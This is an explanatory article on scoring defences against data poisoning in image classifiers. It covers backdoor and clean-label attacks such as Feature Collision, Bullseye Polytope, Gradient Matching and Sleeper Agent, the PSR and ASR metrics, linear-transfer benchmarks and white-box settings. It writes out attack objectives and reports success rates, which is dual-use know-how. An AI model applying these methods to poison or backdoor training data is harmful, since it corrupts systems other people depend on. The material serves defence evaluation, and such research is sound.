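# Testing whether a data-poisoning defence removes the poison: linear-transfer and white-box backdoor tests

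## What is data poisoning, and how is a defence against it usually scored?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters some of a model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because developers build large training sets by scraping the web or collecting user uploads, which produces too much data to check by hand. Most research on defences concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Much of it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 thumbnail-sized pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and aeroplanes.

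### Attacks with and without a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training pictures. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains that pattern. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system poisoned so that it fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a particular symbol on it. In BadNets, an early attack that researchers still use widely, the trigger is a small patch such as a white square, and the attacker also relabels the patched pictures as the class they want the model to output.

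A triggerless attack needs no pattern at test time. The attacker picks one picture in advance, the target, and poisons the training set so that the model misclassifies that picture unaltered. The target might be a photograph of a blue Toyota that the attacker wants to drive past a camera unnoticed. The attack depends heavily on the exact photograph. One triggerless method worked in 92 per cent of trials, but in only 7 per cent when Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target left to right.

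Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, write the two goals as equations. Let $F$ be the trained classifier, $x$ a test picture with correct label $y$, $\rho$ the trigger and $y^{adv}$ the attacker's label. A perfect backdoor gives

$$F(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad F(x+\rho) = y^{adv} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } y \neq y^{adv}.$$

A perfect triggerless attack gives $F(x) = y$ on every test picture except the target $x_\pi$, where $F(x_\pi) = y^{adv}$. Whether or not the attack uses a trigger, the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes, so an owner who checks only that accuracy has no reason to suspect an attack.

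### How a correctly labelled picture can do harm

An attacker who relabels pictures risks detection, because anyone who opens the file can see a frog marked "aeroplane". Many newer attacks therefore use clean-label poisons, which are slightly perturbed pictures with correct labels. The usual limit on the perturbation is 8/255 per pixel. Each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by at most 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 and 16/255 as typical bounds and 1 per cent as the typical share of the training set that the attacker perturbs. On CIFAR-10, that share is 500 of the 50,000 training pictures.

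Such small changes can matter because of how a classifier works inside. All layers but the last form the feature extractor, which turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its features. The last layer, the linear head, multiplies the features by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class, $Wf(x)+b$, and the class with the highest score wins. In an attack called feature collision, the attacker takes a picture of a frog, $x_b$, and searches within the permitted perturbation for the version $x_p$ whose features lie closest to those of the target, say an aeroplane $x_t$:

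$$\min_{x_p} \; \|f(x_p) - f(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_b\|_\infty \le 8/255.$$

The poisoned image still looks like a correctly labelled frog to a person, but its features are close to those of the aeroplane. A classifier head that learns to label it as a frog will therefore tend to label the aeroplane as a frog too.

Most scores in the literature on purification come from tests against three later attacks. Bullseye Polytope extends feature collision by placing several poisons around the target in feature space, so that the target sits near their centre. Gradient Matching, also known as Witches' Brew, makes poisons whose gradients move the weights in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor attack. The attacker synthesises a faint pattern typical of one class, adds it to some pictures of that class,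 and later uses it as the trigger on pictures of other classes.

The victim model is the one trained on the poisoned or defended data, and there are several ways to train it. From-scratch training starts all layers from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights and adjusts all layers, while linear transfer freezes the feature extractor and trains only a new linear head.

### What a defence changes

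Some defences act on the data by filtering out suspect examples. FLARE (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) first trains a model on the suspect dataset and records the most abnormal activations that each picture produces across the hidden layers. It then splits the pictures into two clusters and discards the more stable cluster, on the reasoning that poisons share a trigger and so resemble one another. EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), drops pictures during training when their gradients lie far from those of the rest.

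Purification keeps the pictures but alters them to remove the poison. In one version of PureGen, a diffusion model adds noise to each picture and then removes noise step by step, which should remove the poison too. PureVQ-GAN compresses each picture into a grid of codes and replaces every code with the nearest of 512 stored entries, so a faint perturbation is unlikely to survive. Ordinary JPEG compression is a similar but cruder method, and Bhat and colleagues found that it often beat earlier purpose-built defences.

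The term "purification" is used inconsistently. Hou and colleagues call FLARE "dataset purification", although it deletes examples rather than rewriting them. The term is worth reserving for methods that rewrite examples, because filters and purifiers fail differently. A filter leaves any poison it misses in the dataset at full strength, whereas a purifier may leave a weakened trace of the poison in every poisoned example it rewrites.

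Other defences alter the training procedure instead of the data, for example by using heavy augmentation (random crops, flips and mixtures of pictures), training on deliberately perturbed examples or limiting the size of gradients. Some defences repair the trained model, using methods such as pruning neurons that stay dormant on clean pictures, or reconstructing a likely trigger and training the model to ignore it. Detectors flag a suspicious model or input without changing either.

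### Two success rates

For triggerless attacks the standard measure is the poison success rate (PSR). The evaluator runs $T$ independent trials. Trial $i$ has its own target $x_i$, its own poisons and its own victim model $F_i$, and

$$\mathrm{PSR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[F_i(x_i) = y_i^{adv}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For backdoors the measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Here the evaluator takes one victim $F$, adds the trigger to $N$ test pictures from outside the attacker's class, and counts how many receive the attacker's label:

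$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[F(x_j+\rho) = y^{adv}\right].$$

PSR and ASR are both percentages, but they count different things. PSR counts trials, each with one target picture. If an evaluator runs 50 trials, as Bhat and colleagues did for Bullseye Polytope, the score can move only in steps of 2 points, and each step represents one model that failed on its target picture. ASR counts pictures within one model. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test pictures outside any given class, so an ASR of 1 per cent means the model gave the attacker's answer on about 90 of them. Some of those answers may be ordinary mistakes that a clean model would also make.

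An average can also hide large differences between classes. Bhat and colleagues trained a separate model for a trigger aimed at each of the ten classes. Without a defence, Narcissus reached a mean ASR of 43.95 per cent, but the standard deviation was 33.6 points and the worst class reached 93.59 per cent. PSR similarly depends on which targets are chosen. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) finds that images that a model classifies confidently throughout training are harder to poison on CIFAR-10, though the relation was inconsistent on the larger TinyImageNet. An evaluator who happens to draw easy targets will therefore report a stronger attack.

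Authors use different names for these scores. Branch and colleagues use "PSR" for both backdoor and triggerless attacks, while *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses "ASR" for triggerless ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* uses "attack success rate" for both a share of trials in triggerless attacks and a share of 1,000 patched test pictures in backdoor attacks. In its backdoor tests, EPIC lowered the average rate from 78.54 to 11.55 per cent.

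The denominator can also differ between papers. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) scores defences only on poisons that succeed without a defence, so the initial success rate is 100 per cent, and reports an average of 3.67 per cent with its own method. If the attack had worked in 44 per cent of all trials without a defence, and the defence created no new successes, that score would correspond to about 1.6 per cent of all trials. Neither convention is wrong, but their figures can't be compared directly.

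### The usual report

An evaluator usually poisons a training set with a published attack, applies the defence, and trains a victim model on the result with a standard recipe. The victim is often a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained from random weights. The evaluator then measures PSR or ASR, and also clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary test pictures the victim classifies correctly. Triggerless attacks require a new victim for every trial, but the recipe stays the same.

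Bhat and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10 for the version of PureGen that uses an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural a picture looks and nudges it towards a better score:

| Attack | What the score counts | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching, from scratch | 100 trials | 44% | 1% | 94.84%, 92.98% |
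| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 50 trials | 46% | 0% | 89.84%, 87.52% |
| Narcissus, from scratch | triggered pictures, averaged over ten triggers | 43.95% | 1.39% | 94.89%, 92.92% |

Clean accuracy should be reported with the attack success rate (ASR) because a defender can nearly always lower the ASR by damaging the pictures. *Mendata* (2023) describes this trade-off for purifiers that perturb the training data increasingly strongly. When the diffusion version of PureGen was tested against a stronger Narcissus attack, with perturbations of 16/255, going from 75 to 150 purification steps lowered the average ASR from 7.14 to 4.15 per cent and clean accuracy from 91.04 to 89.60 per cent. However, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 defence papers and found that fewer than half report clean accuracy.

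A good result in this format shows that a known attack that used to work on a certain kind of victim now mostly fails on it. Describing the result in broader terms can mislead. Hou and colleagues, for example, plot a "backdoor elimination rate", which they calculate as 100 per cent minus ASR. If a defence brings ASR down to 1 per cent, the elimination rate is 99 per cent, meaning that 99 per cent of the triggered test pictures did not receive the attacker's label. A reader could easily misread this as showing that almost nothing of the backdoor is left.

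The gap is easiest to see in a model that nobody has poisoned. Suppose a trigger distorts pictures enough that such a model puts 25 per cent of them in the attacker's class by mistake. By the formula, only 75 per cent of the backdoor would count as eliminated, even though the model never had one. The formula can also overstate removal, since a low ASR for one trigger does not directly measure how the model responds to other inputs that might set off the same behaviour.

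The usual report also covers only one way of using the data. Another developer may use the same purified pictures to train a linear head on frozen features, and a trace of poison too weak to affect a model trained from scratch may be strong enough to affect this one. The format also does not require a test against an attacker who knows about the defence. *DataElixir* (2023), which purifies pictures with a diffusion model, is one of the papers that add such a test. The attacker passes the triggered pictures through the same purifier at test time, so that they carry whatever remnant of the trigger survived in the training data. If the victim model had learned that remnant, these pictures should activate the backdoor. ASR rose slightly but stayed below 5 per cent for every attack. Finally, a developer who receives a defended model and fine-tunes it for a new task cannot tell from its old ASR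 how the new model will behave.

Whether the defended data still carry usable poison and whether the defended model still contains a backdoor are separate questions that need different tests. To test the data, an evaluator holds the dataset fixed and varies how victims train on it. To test the model, the evaluator starts from the finished weights and varies the triggers or trains the model further. A single low attack success rate (ASR) cannot distinguish between three possibilities. The data may be clean. They may also contain residual poison that the model did not learn under one training recipe, in which case the model is sound but the dataset is still a danger to its next user. Or the model may have learned a backdoor that the original trigger no longer activates, which would stay in the weights even if the dataset were later cleaned perfectly.

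## How does a linear-transfer test work?

Developers use linear transfer, which trains a new linear head on a frozen feature extractor, when they have few pictures of their own. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the benefit on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on them reached 59.7 per cent test accuracy, while a new head on a frozen, pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 80.4 per cent.

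In a linear-transfer test of a defence, the evaluator trains only the victim's linear head on the defended data and checks whether the attack still works. This tests the data, since the evaluator throws the trained head away afterwards.

### The benchmark

The standard version of the test comes from a benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues built to compare attacks. Earlier papers had tried each attack on its own choice of network, classes and perturbation limit, often with only 30 or 50 trials, and some had used the same pictures for pre-training and fine-tuning. The benchmark fixes these choices. One triggerless trial on CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

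1. The evaluator takes a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of thumbnails in 100 other classes, and freezes all layers but the last. The benchmark supplies this network, so everyone tests on the same features.
2. Using a fixed random seed, the evaluator draws a target from the test pictures, the class the attacker wants it to receive, and 25 training pictures of that class.
3. The attacker, who has the weights of the frozen network, perturbs those 25 pictures by at most 8/255 per pixel. The resulting poisons keep their correct labels and join 2,475 untouched pictures, which makes 250 pictures per class.
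4. The evaluator trains a new ten-class head on the 2,500 pictures for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and drops to 0.001 after the 30th epoch. Random crops and flips apply to poisons and clean pictures alike.
5. The evaluator gives the unaltered target to the finished model and records a success if the model returns the attacker's label.

The evaluator repeats this for 100 trials and reports the PSR. Because the seeds are fixed, every attack is given the same targets and starting pictures, so no attack can score well because it was given easier ones. The fixed seeds also let an evaluator compare two defences trial by trial. For backdoor attacks, the benchmark allows any 5-by-5-pixel trigger patch.

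Twenty-five poisons are 1 per cent of the dataset but 10 per cent of the 250 pictures in the attacker's class. To see whether one person could supply that many, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14, depending on the class. They concluded that 25 in 250 is a large budget for a realistic attacker.

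A very low PSR can also occur without any poison. A head with 80 per cent accuracy misclassifies about one randomly drawn target in five. If those mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 2 per cent of targets would receive the attacker's label by chance. A PSR of 1 or 2 per cent is therefore weak evidence that poison survived, unless control heads trained on unpoisoned data classify the same targets correctly.

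### Where the defence goes

The benchmark has no step for a defence, so an evaluator has to add one. A purifier should run after the attacker makes the poisons and before the evaluator trains the head. It has to rewrite all 2,500 pictures, because a defender does not know which 25 are poisons. The frozen extractor then turns the rewritten pictures into features, and the evaluator trains the new head on those features.

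Branch and colleagues insert PureVQ-GAN at the equivalent point of ordinary training, by passing each small batch of pictures through the purifier before computing the classifier's gradients. Their method also purifies test pictures before classifying them. In a linear-transfer test, purifying the target would shift its features, so the attack might fail for that reason even if the training data still carried the poison. An evaluator who wants to know whether the poison has been removed from the data should therefore leave the target unpurified. Branch and colleagues report Bullseye Polytope results only for fine-tuning, so their score of 0 per cent does not show how PureVQ-GAN would perform when the extractor stays frozen.

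Other defences act while the head trains. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* applies its filter, EPIC, after every epoch of linear transfer. The paper also uses a larger dataset than the benchmark, with 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures instead of 25 among 2,500. Both tests can be reported as "linear transfer at 1 per cent", but they are not equally hard. When Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged their own dataset in the same way, keeping 1 per cent poisons, the success rate of an attack called Convex Polytope fell from 33 to 4 per cent.

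The extractor is trained only on clean pictures and stays frozen during the test, so if targets receive the attacker's label more often than in the control runs, the cause must be in the defended pictures. The test therefore measures whether the defended data still contain poison that works through a known, clean extractor. It does not examine a model trained from scratch on the same data, so a low score cannot rule out a backdoor in such a model's early layers.

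### Why frozen features help the attacker

Because the extractor stays frozen, the attacker can compute in advance exactly where each poison will land in feature space, and that position won't change during training. The attacker would have to predict how the features will change if all layers were trained.

The effect on training is easy to derive. Suppose a picture has features $f$ and label $y$. The head converts its scores, $Wf+b$, into a vector of class probabilities $p$. Training lowers the loss $L=-\log p_y$, which is small when the head gives the correct label a high probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is

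$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,f^{\top},$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the label and 0 elsewhere. The bracket is the head's prediction error, so the gradient is the error multiplied by the features.

If a poison has the same features as the target, the head must compute the same probabilities for both pictures, whatever the values of $W$. Because the poison carries the attacker's label, its gradient at every step is exactly the one the target would produce if it were in the training set with that wrong label. The attacker gets this effect without relabelling any picture.

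*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* states that, for a triggerless attack to work in general, the average gradient of the poisons should stay close to the gradient of the mislabelled target throughout training. With frozen features, one successful match in feature space is enough. In from-scratch training, the features change at every step, and a match that the attacker prepared on one network may disappear on another.

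Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) compared the two situations in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. For linear transfer, they froze InceptionV3, a network pre-trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and trained a new last layer to tell dogs from fish. The training set held 1,800 clean photographs and one poison. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test photographs as the target, and the poison made the network misclassify the target every time. Accuracy on other photographs fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The poison rotated the boundary between dogs and fish by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first epoch.

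Shafahi and colleagues caution that a perfect score is not typical of linear transfer. Their last layer had 2,048 trainable weights for 1,801 examples, so it could fit every training picture, including the poison. But the benchmark's head also fits its training data closely. After training on 2,500 pictures, it classifies 99.98 per cent of them correctly, an average of fewer than one error, so it probably fits most of the poisons too.

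Shafahi and colleagues got a different result when they trained all layers of a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Before the network trained on the poison, a poisoned frog had almost the same features as the target aeroplane. Afterwards the early layers had changed, and the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target's were still close to those of other aeroplanes. The last layer's decision boundary had hardly moved. To get a success rate of about 60 per cent, they needed around 50 poisons per target and had to blend the target image into each one at 30 per cent opacity.

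### How the attacks place their poisons

Three attacks exploit frozen features, and they differ in where they put the poisons relative to the target. Feature Collision tries to put each poison on top of it. The benchmark uses the version given earlier, with a fixed limit of 8/255 per pixel. The original version has a penalty in place of the limit:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2,$$

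where $x_t$ is again the target and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the clean picture $x_b$. Each iteration moves the picture's features towards those of the target and then pulls the picture itself part of the way back to $x_b$.

Poisons can fail even when they are the training points nearest to the target. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, drew an example with two features in which a straight boundary still separates the two nearest poisons from the target. They proved that no such boundary exists exactly when the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Geometrically, this means the target lies inside the polytope, the solid shape with the poisons at its corners.

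If the target lies inside the polytope, its features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. The head's score for the attacker's class minus its score for any other class is a linear function of the features plus a constant. If this difference is positive at every poison, it is positive at every weighted average of them, including the target. If the target lies outside the polytope, a flat boundary can separate it from all the poisons, so at least one linear classifier gives the poisons their labels and still classifies the target correctly.

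Convex Polytope turns this condition into an objective. With $k$ poisons $x_p^{(j)}$ made from clean pictures $x_b^{(j)}$, and a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{c_j\},\{x_p^{(j)}\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\big\|f(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j f(x_p^{(j)})\big\|_2^2}{\|f(x_t)\|_2^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1,\quad c_j\ge 0,\quad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

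The attacker alternates between finding the best weights $c_j$ for the current poisons and taking a gradient step on the poisons. No single poison has to match the target, so the target is less visible in the poison images. An attacker who does not know the victim's extractor can sum the same objective over several substitute networks and hope that the polytope also encloses the target in the victim's feature space.

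This objective reaches zero as soon as the target is anywhere inside the polytope, even just inside the edge. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed all the weights at $1/k$ instead:

$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\big\|f(x_t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f(x_p^{(j)})\big\|_2^2}{\|f(x_t)\|_2^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

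The target now sits at the centre of the poisons, so a small difference between the attacker's features and the victim's is less likely to push it outside. To check that the centring was responsible, and not just fixing the weights, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The attack generally worked better the more even the weights were. Dropping the search for weights also cut the time to make five poisons on 18 substitute networks from 1,002 minutes to 47.

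The guarantee for a target inside the polytope holds only if the head gives every poison its label, which it may not do in practice. When Aghakhani and colleagues used five poisons against extractors whose exact weights the attacker did not have, the heads labelled the poisons correctly 84 per cent of the time, and the attack succeeded in 42.5 per cent of trials. The failed trials included some where the poisons did not surround the target in the victim's feature space.

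All three attacks weaken when the victim trains every layer. In that setting, Zhu and colleagues found that Convex Polytope almost never succeeded when it matched only the last layer's features, and they had to match features at several depths to get results. The benchmark's transfer test omits Gradient Matching, which was designed for victims trained from scratch, because its inventors had not considered transfer learning. A defence's linear-transfer and from-scratch scores therefore usually come from different attacks.

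### How many of the poisons matter

A defence does not need to neutralise every poison if only some of them make the attack succeed. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* calls poisons effective if the attack still works with them alone and the remaining poisons cannot make it work without them. The researchers trained on different combinations of 500 poisons to look for the smallest subset that could account for a successful attack. About 90 per cent of the poisons were effective in linear transfer, compared with 8 per cent in from-scratch training.

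They attribute the gap to the attacker having an easier matching problem in linear transfer. The gradient of a linear head has far fewer dimensions than the gradient of a whole network, so a perturbation within 8/255 can bring many more pictures close to the target's gradient. This agrees with the derivation above, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different attacks, Bullseye Polytope for transfer and Gradient Matching for training from scratch.

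The percentages also don't show how many poisons a defender must remove. If 450 were the smallest number that could succeed, spoiling any 51 of the 500 would stop the attack, and a high share of effective poisons would make the attack fragile. The figures are better evidence about how many poisons come close to the target than about how much purification is enough. Following a single head as its poisons become weaker helps show how much is enough.

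### A worked example

Suppose the frozen extractor produces three features. The first is high for birds, the second is high for dogs, and the third is high only for pictures with a rare detail. All clean birds lie at $(2,0,0)$ with the label $-1$, and all clean dogs lie at $(0,2,0)$ with the label $+1$. The target is an unusual bird at $(2,0,3)$, which the attacker wants the model to classify as a dog.

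The head has three weights $w=(w_1,w_2,w_3)$ and no added constant. It answers "dog" when $w\cdot f$ is positive and "bird" when it is negative. To make the answer exact, take the maximum-margin head, which has the smallest weights that put every training example at least 1 on the correct side of zero:

$$\min_w \|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot f_i)\ge 1\;\text{ for every example } i.$$

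On clean data, the birds require $w_1\le-0.5$ and the dogs require $w_2\ge0.5$. No clean picture has the third feature, so $w_3=0$. The target scores $2\times(-0.5)+3\times0=-1$, and the head correctly classifies it as a bird.

Poisons that collide perfectly with the target have the same features, $(2,0,3)$, but the label "dog". Adding them to the training set imposes the constraint $2w_1+3w_3\ge1$. The clean birds keep $w_1$ at $-0.5$, so $w_3$ has to rise to $2/3$. The target then scores $+1$, so the head classifies it as a dog.

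Next, suppose a purifier moves the first two features halfway back to those of a clean dog and cuts the third from 3 to 0.5. The poisons are now at $(1,1,0.5)$ and require $w_1+w_2+0.5w_3\ge1$. With $w_1$ at $-0.5$, this becomes $w_2+0.5w_3\ge1.5$, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are $w_2=1.2$ and $w_3=0.6$. The target scores $-1+3\times0.6=+0.8$ and is still a dog to this head. The same calculation for stronger purification completes the table:

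| Features of the poisons | Weights of the head | Target's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 3), not purified | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.67) | +1 | dog |
| (1, 1, 0.5), half purified | (−0.5, 1.2, 0.6) | +0.8 | dog |
| (0.2, 1.8, 0.1), nearly clean | (−0.5, 0.61, 0.03) | −0.9 | bird |
| (0, 2, 0), fully clean | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | −1 | bird |

Half purification made the poisons' third feature six times smaller, but the head's weight on that feature fell only from 0.67 to 0.6. The half-purified poisons lie midway between birds and dogs on the first two features, so those features aren't enough to put them on the dog side. Raising $w_3$ can move them there without changing the scores of clean pictures, which have none of the third feature. The target has a lot of it, so the raised weight has its full effect on the target even though little of the feature remains in the poisons.

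The amplification depends on how closely the head fits the poisons. A head with a strong penalty on large weights, or one whose training stops early, might leave the half-purified poisons on the wrong side of the boundary and classify the target as a bird. The benchmark's head fits its training data almost perfectly, so it is closer to the one in the example.

PSR does not show all of this gradual change. It counts scores of $+1$ and $+0.8$ as equal successes, and $-0.9$ and $-1$ as equal failures, although the nearly clean poisons still moved the target's score by 0.1. An evaluator who records the target's score as well as its label in every trial can detect residual poison that is too weak to change the label.

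Real attacks also lose strength unevenly as perturbations shrink. Aghakhani and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope in linear transfer with five poisons. When they lowered the limit on each pixel's change from 0.1 of the colour range to 0.03 (close to 8/255), the attack's success rate fell only from 42.5 to 33 per cent. At 0.01 it fell to 4.5 per cent. An attack can therefore keep most of its success when the permitted perturbation is cut by more than two-thirds. However, they optimised the poisons afresh for each limit, so these figures do not measure how much of an attack would survive a purifier.

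## What does white-box mean, and how much does it change the score?

In the linear-transfer benchmark, the attacker has the weights of the frozen network that the victim will use. Researchers call this a white-box test, but they also use the term when the attacker controls all of training or knows which defence the victim runs. Two defences that both withstood "white-box attacks" may therefore have been tested against attackers with very different knowledge or control.

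### What the attacker may know

The benchmark also has a black-box test. Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker make the poisons on a ResNet-18, then train heads on two extractors the attacker has never seen, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2, and report the average result. Aghakhani and colleagues also test a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the extractor's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its weights.

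Even these black-box attackers know a lot. Aghakhani and colleagues normally assume that the attacker has the pictures used to train the victim's extractor and can train substitute networks on them. In the benchmark, the attacker's network and both unseen extractors were all trained on CIFAR-100. In both cases, the attacker doesn't know the victim's network but has a closely related one.

Abad and colleagues define the term much more broadly in their survey of backdoor defences. In their white-box setting, both attacker and defender have full access to the model, training procedure and training data, although the defender does not know whether the data are poisoned. An attacker has this access when they build a backdoor into their own model and publish it for others to use. In the black-box setting, an attacker might put stickers on stop signs and hope that someone photographs them for a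 training set. Settings in between are grey-box, including those where the attacker can poison some of the data but cannot control training. By this definition, the benchmark's white-box test is grey-box.

Knowledge of the defence is separate from knowledge of the model. An attacker can have every weight of the victim's extractor without knowing that a purifier will rewrite the poisons, and the reverse is also possible. "Adaptive" is a clearer term than "white-box" for an attack designed around a defence.

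### Why from-scratch training cannot be white-box in the benchmark's sense

A frozen extractor exists before the attack begins, so the attacker can have a copy. A victim trained from scratch has no weights yet when the attacker makes the poisons, and the poisons will help determine what those weights become. Let $\delta$ stand for the perturbations and $\theta$ for the victim's weights. For a triggerless attack on the target $x_t$, the attacker wants to solve

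$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x_t;\theta(\delta)),\,y^{adv}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is zero for every clean picture and stays within the perturbation limit for the poisons. The second expression is the victim's entire training run, and changing any poison changes its result. An attacker who knows the architecture, the data and the learning rate still does not know the random starting weights or the order in which the pictures will arrive. Solving the problem exactly would also mean computing gradients through the whole of training, which is intractable for deep networks.

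Attackers therefore train a substitute network, called a surrogate, and use it to predict how the victim will respond. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced Gradient Matching for this situation, as an attack on new, randomly initialised models. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, adapted the idea to backdoors. Their attacker perturbs the poisons to minimise

$$1-\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{train}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{adv}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{train}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{adv}\|},$$

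where $L_{train}$ is the average loss on the correctly labelled poisons and $L_{adv}$ is the average loss on triggered pictures of another class carrying the attacker's label. When the expression is close to zero, a training step on the poisons moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step that teaches the backdoor.

A surrogate trained only on clean data approximates the victim poorly, because the victim will train on the poisons. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate four times while making the poisons, each time on their current versions. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack success rate from 63.49 to 85.27 per cent. The surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18s but started from different random weights, so the test was grey-box, which is about as close to white-box as tests that train the victim from scratch usually come.

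### The benchmark's results

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran six attacks through the benchmark, of which four are triggerless and two are backdoors with correct labels. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker perturbs a picture to make it hard to classify and then adds a patch, which encourages the model to rely on the patch. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker moves a picture's features towards those of a patched picture from another class, so the poison contains no patch.

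The table gives the percentage of trials in which each attack succeeded. The benchmark scores both backdoor and triggerless attacks this way, so none of these figures is an ASR as defined earlier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box transfer | TinyImageNet, black-box transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
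| Feature Collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient Matching (Witches' Brew) | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

These figures come from the main text of the 2021 paper. Its appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer rates for every attack except Bullseye Polytope, including 2 per cent instead of 10 for the hidden-trigger backdoor in the white-box test.

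Bullseye Polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 falls by nine-tenths, to 8.5 per cent, when the attacker has not seen the victim's extractor. Some of the remaining successes are probably chance. The two black-box heads misclassify about 23 per cent of ordinary test pictures, so by the earlier calculation about 2.5 per cent of targets would get the attacker's label without any poison.

The fall is so steep partly because the attacker prepared the poisons on a single network. In another experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed the attacker 100 poisons, made on several architectures at once. Feature Collision's black-box success rose from 5 to 33 per cent, while its white-box success fell from 59 to 40 per cent. A low black-box score may therefore mean that the attacker did little to compensate for not knowing the victim network.

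The from-scratch scores on CIFAR-10 combine results from victims whose architecture was available to the attacker with results from victims whose architecture was not. Gradient Matching's 26 per cent is the average of 45 per cent on ResNet-18 (the architecture available to the attacker), 25 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent on VGG11. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports 45 per cent for the same attack because its victims were all ResNet-18s.

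Bullseye Polytope's from-scratch result on TinyImageNet is surprising for an attack designed for transfer learning. The attacker had some advantages in this test, because the victim had the same architecture as the attacker's network and the 250 poisons made up half of the 500 training pictures in their class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials to limit computation. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 and Gradient Matching in 8, a difference too small to rank the two attacks.

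### Stronger backdoors since the benchmark

Newer clean-label backdoors are much stronger than the ones that look harmless in the benchmark. Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with the benchmark's two backdoors on CIFAR-10, training victims from scratch with 500 poisons and perturbations of up to 16/255. Sleeper Agent reached an average ASR of 80 per cent across three architectures, while the older attacks each averaged about 4 per cent.

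Much of that strength depends on the larger perturbation. At 8/255, the benchmark's limit, Sleeper Agent's ASR on ResNet-18 was 37.32 per cent instead of 85.27. It also dropped to about 30 per cent when the attacker made the poisons on a single ResNet-18 and the victim used a different architecture. It averaged 58 per cent when the attacker used a group of four surrogates, none of which shared the victim's architecture.

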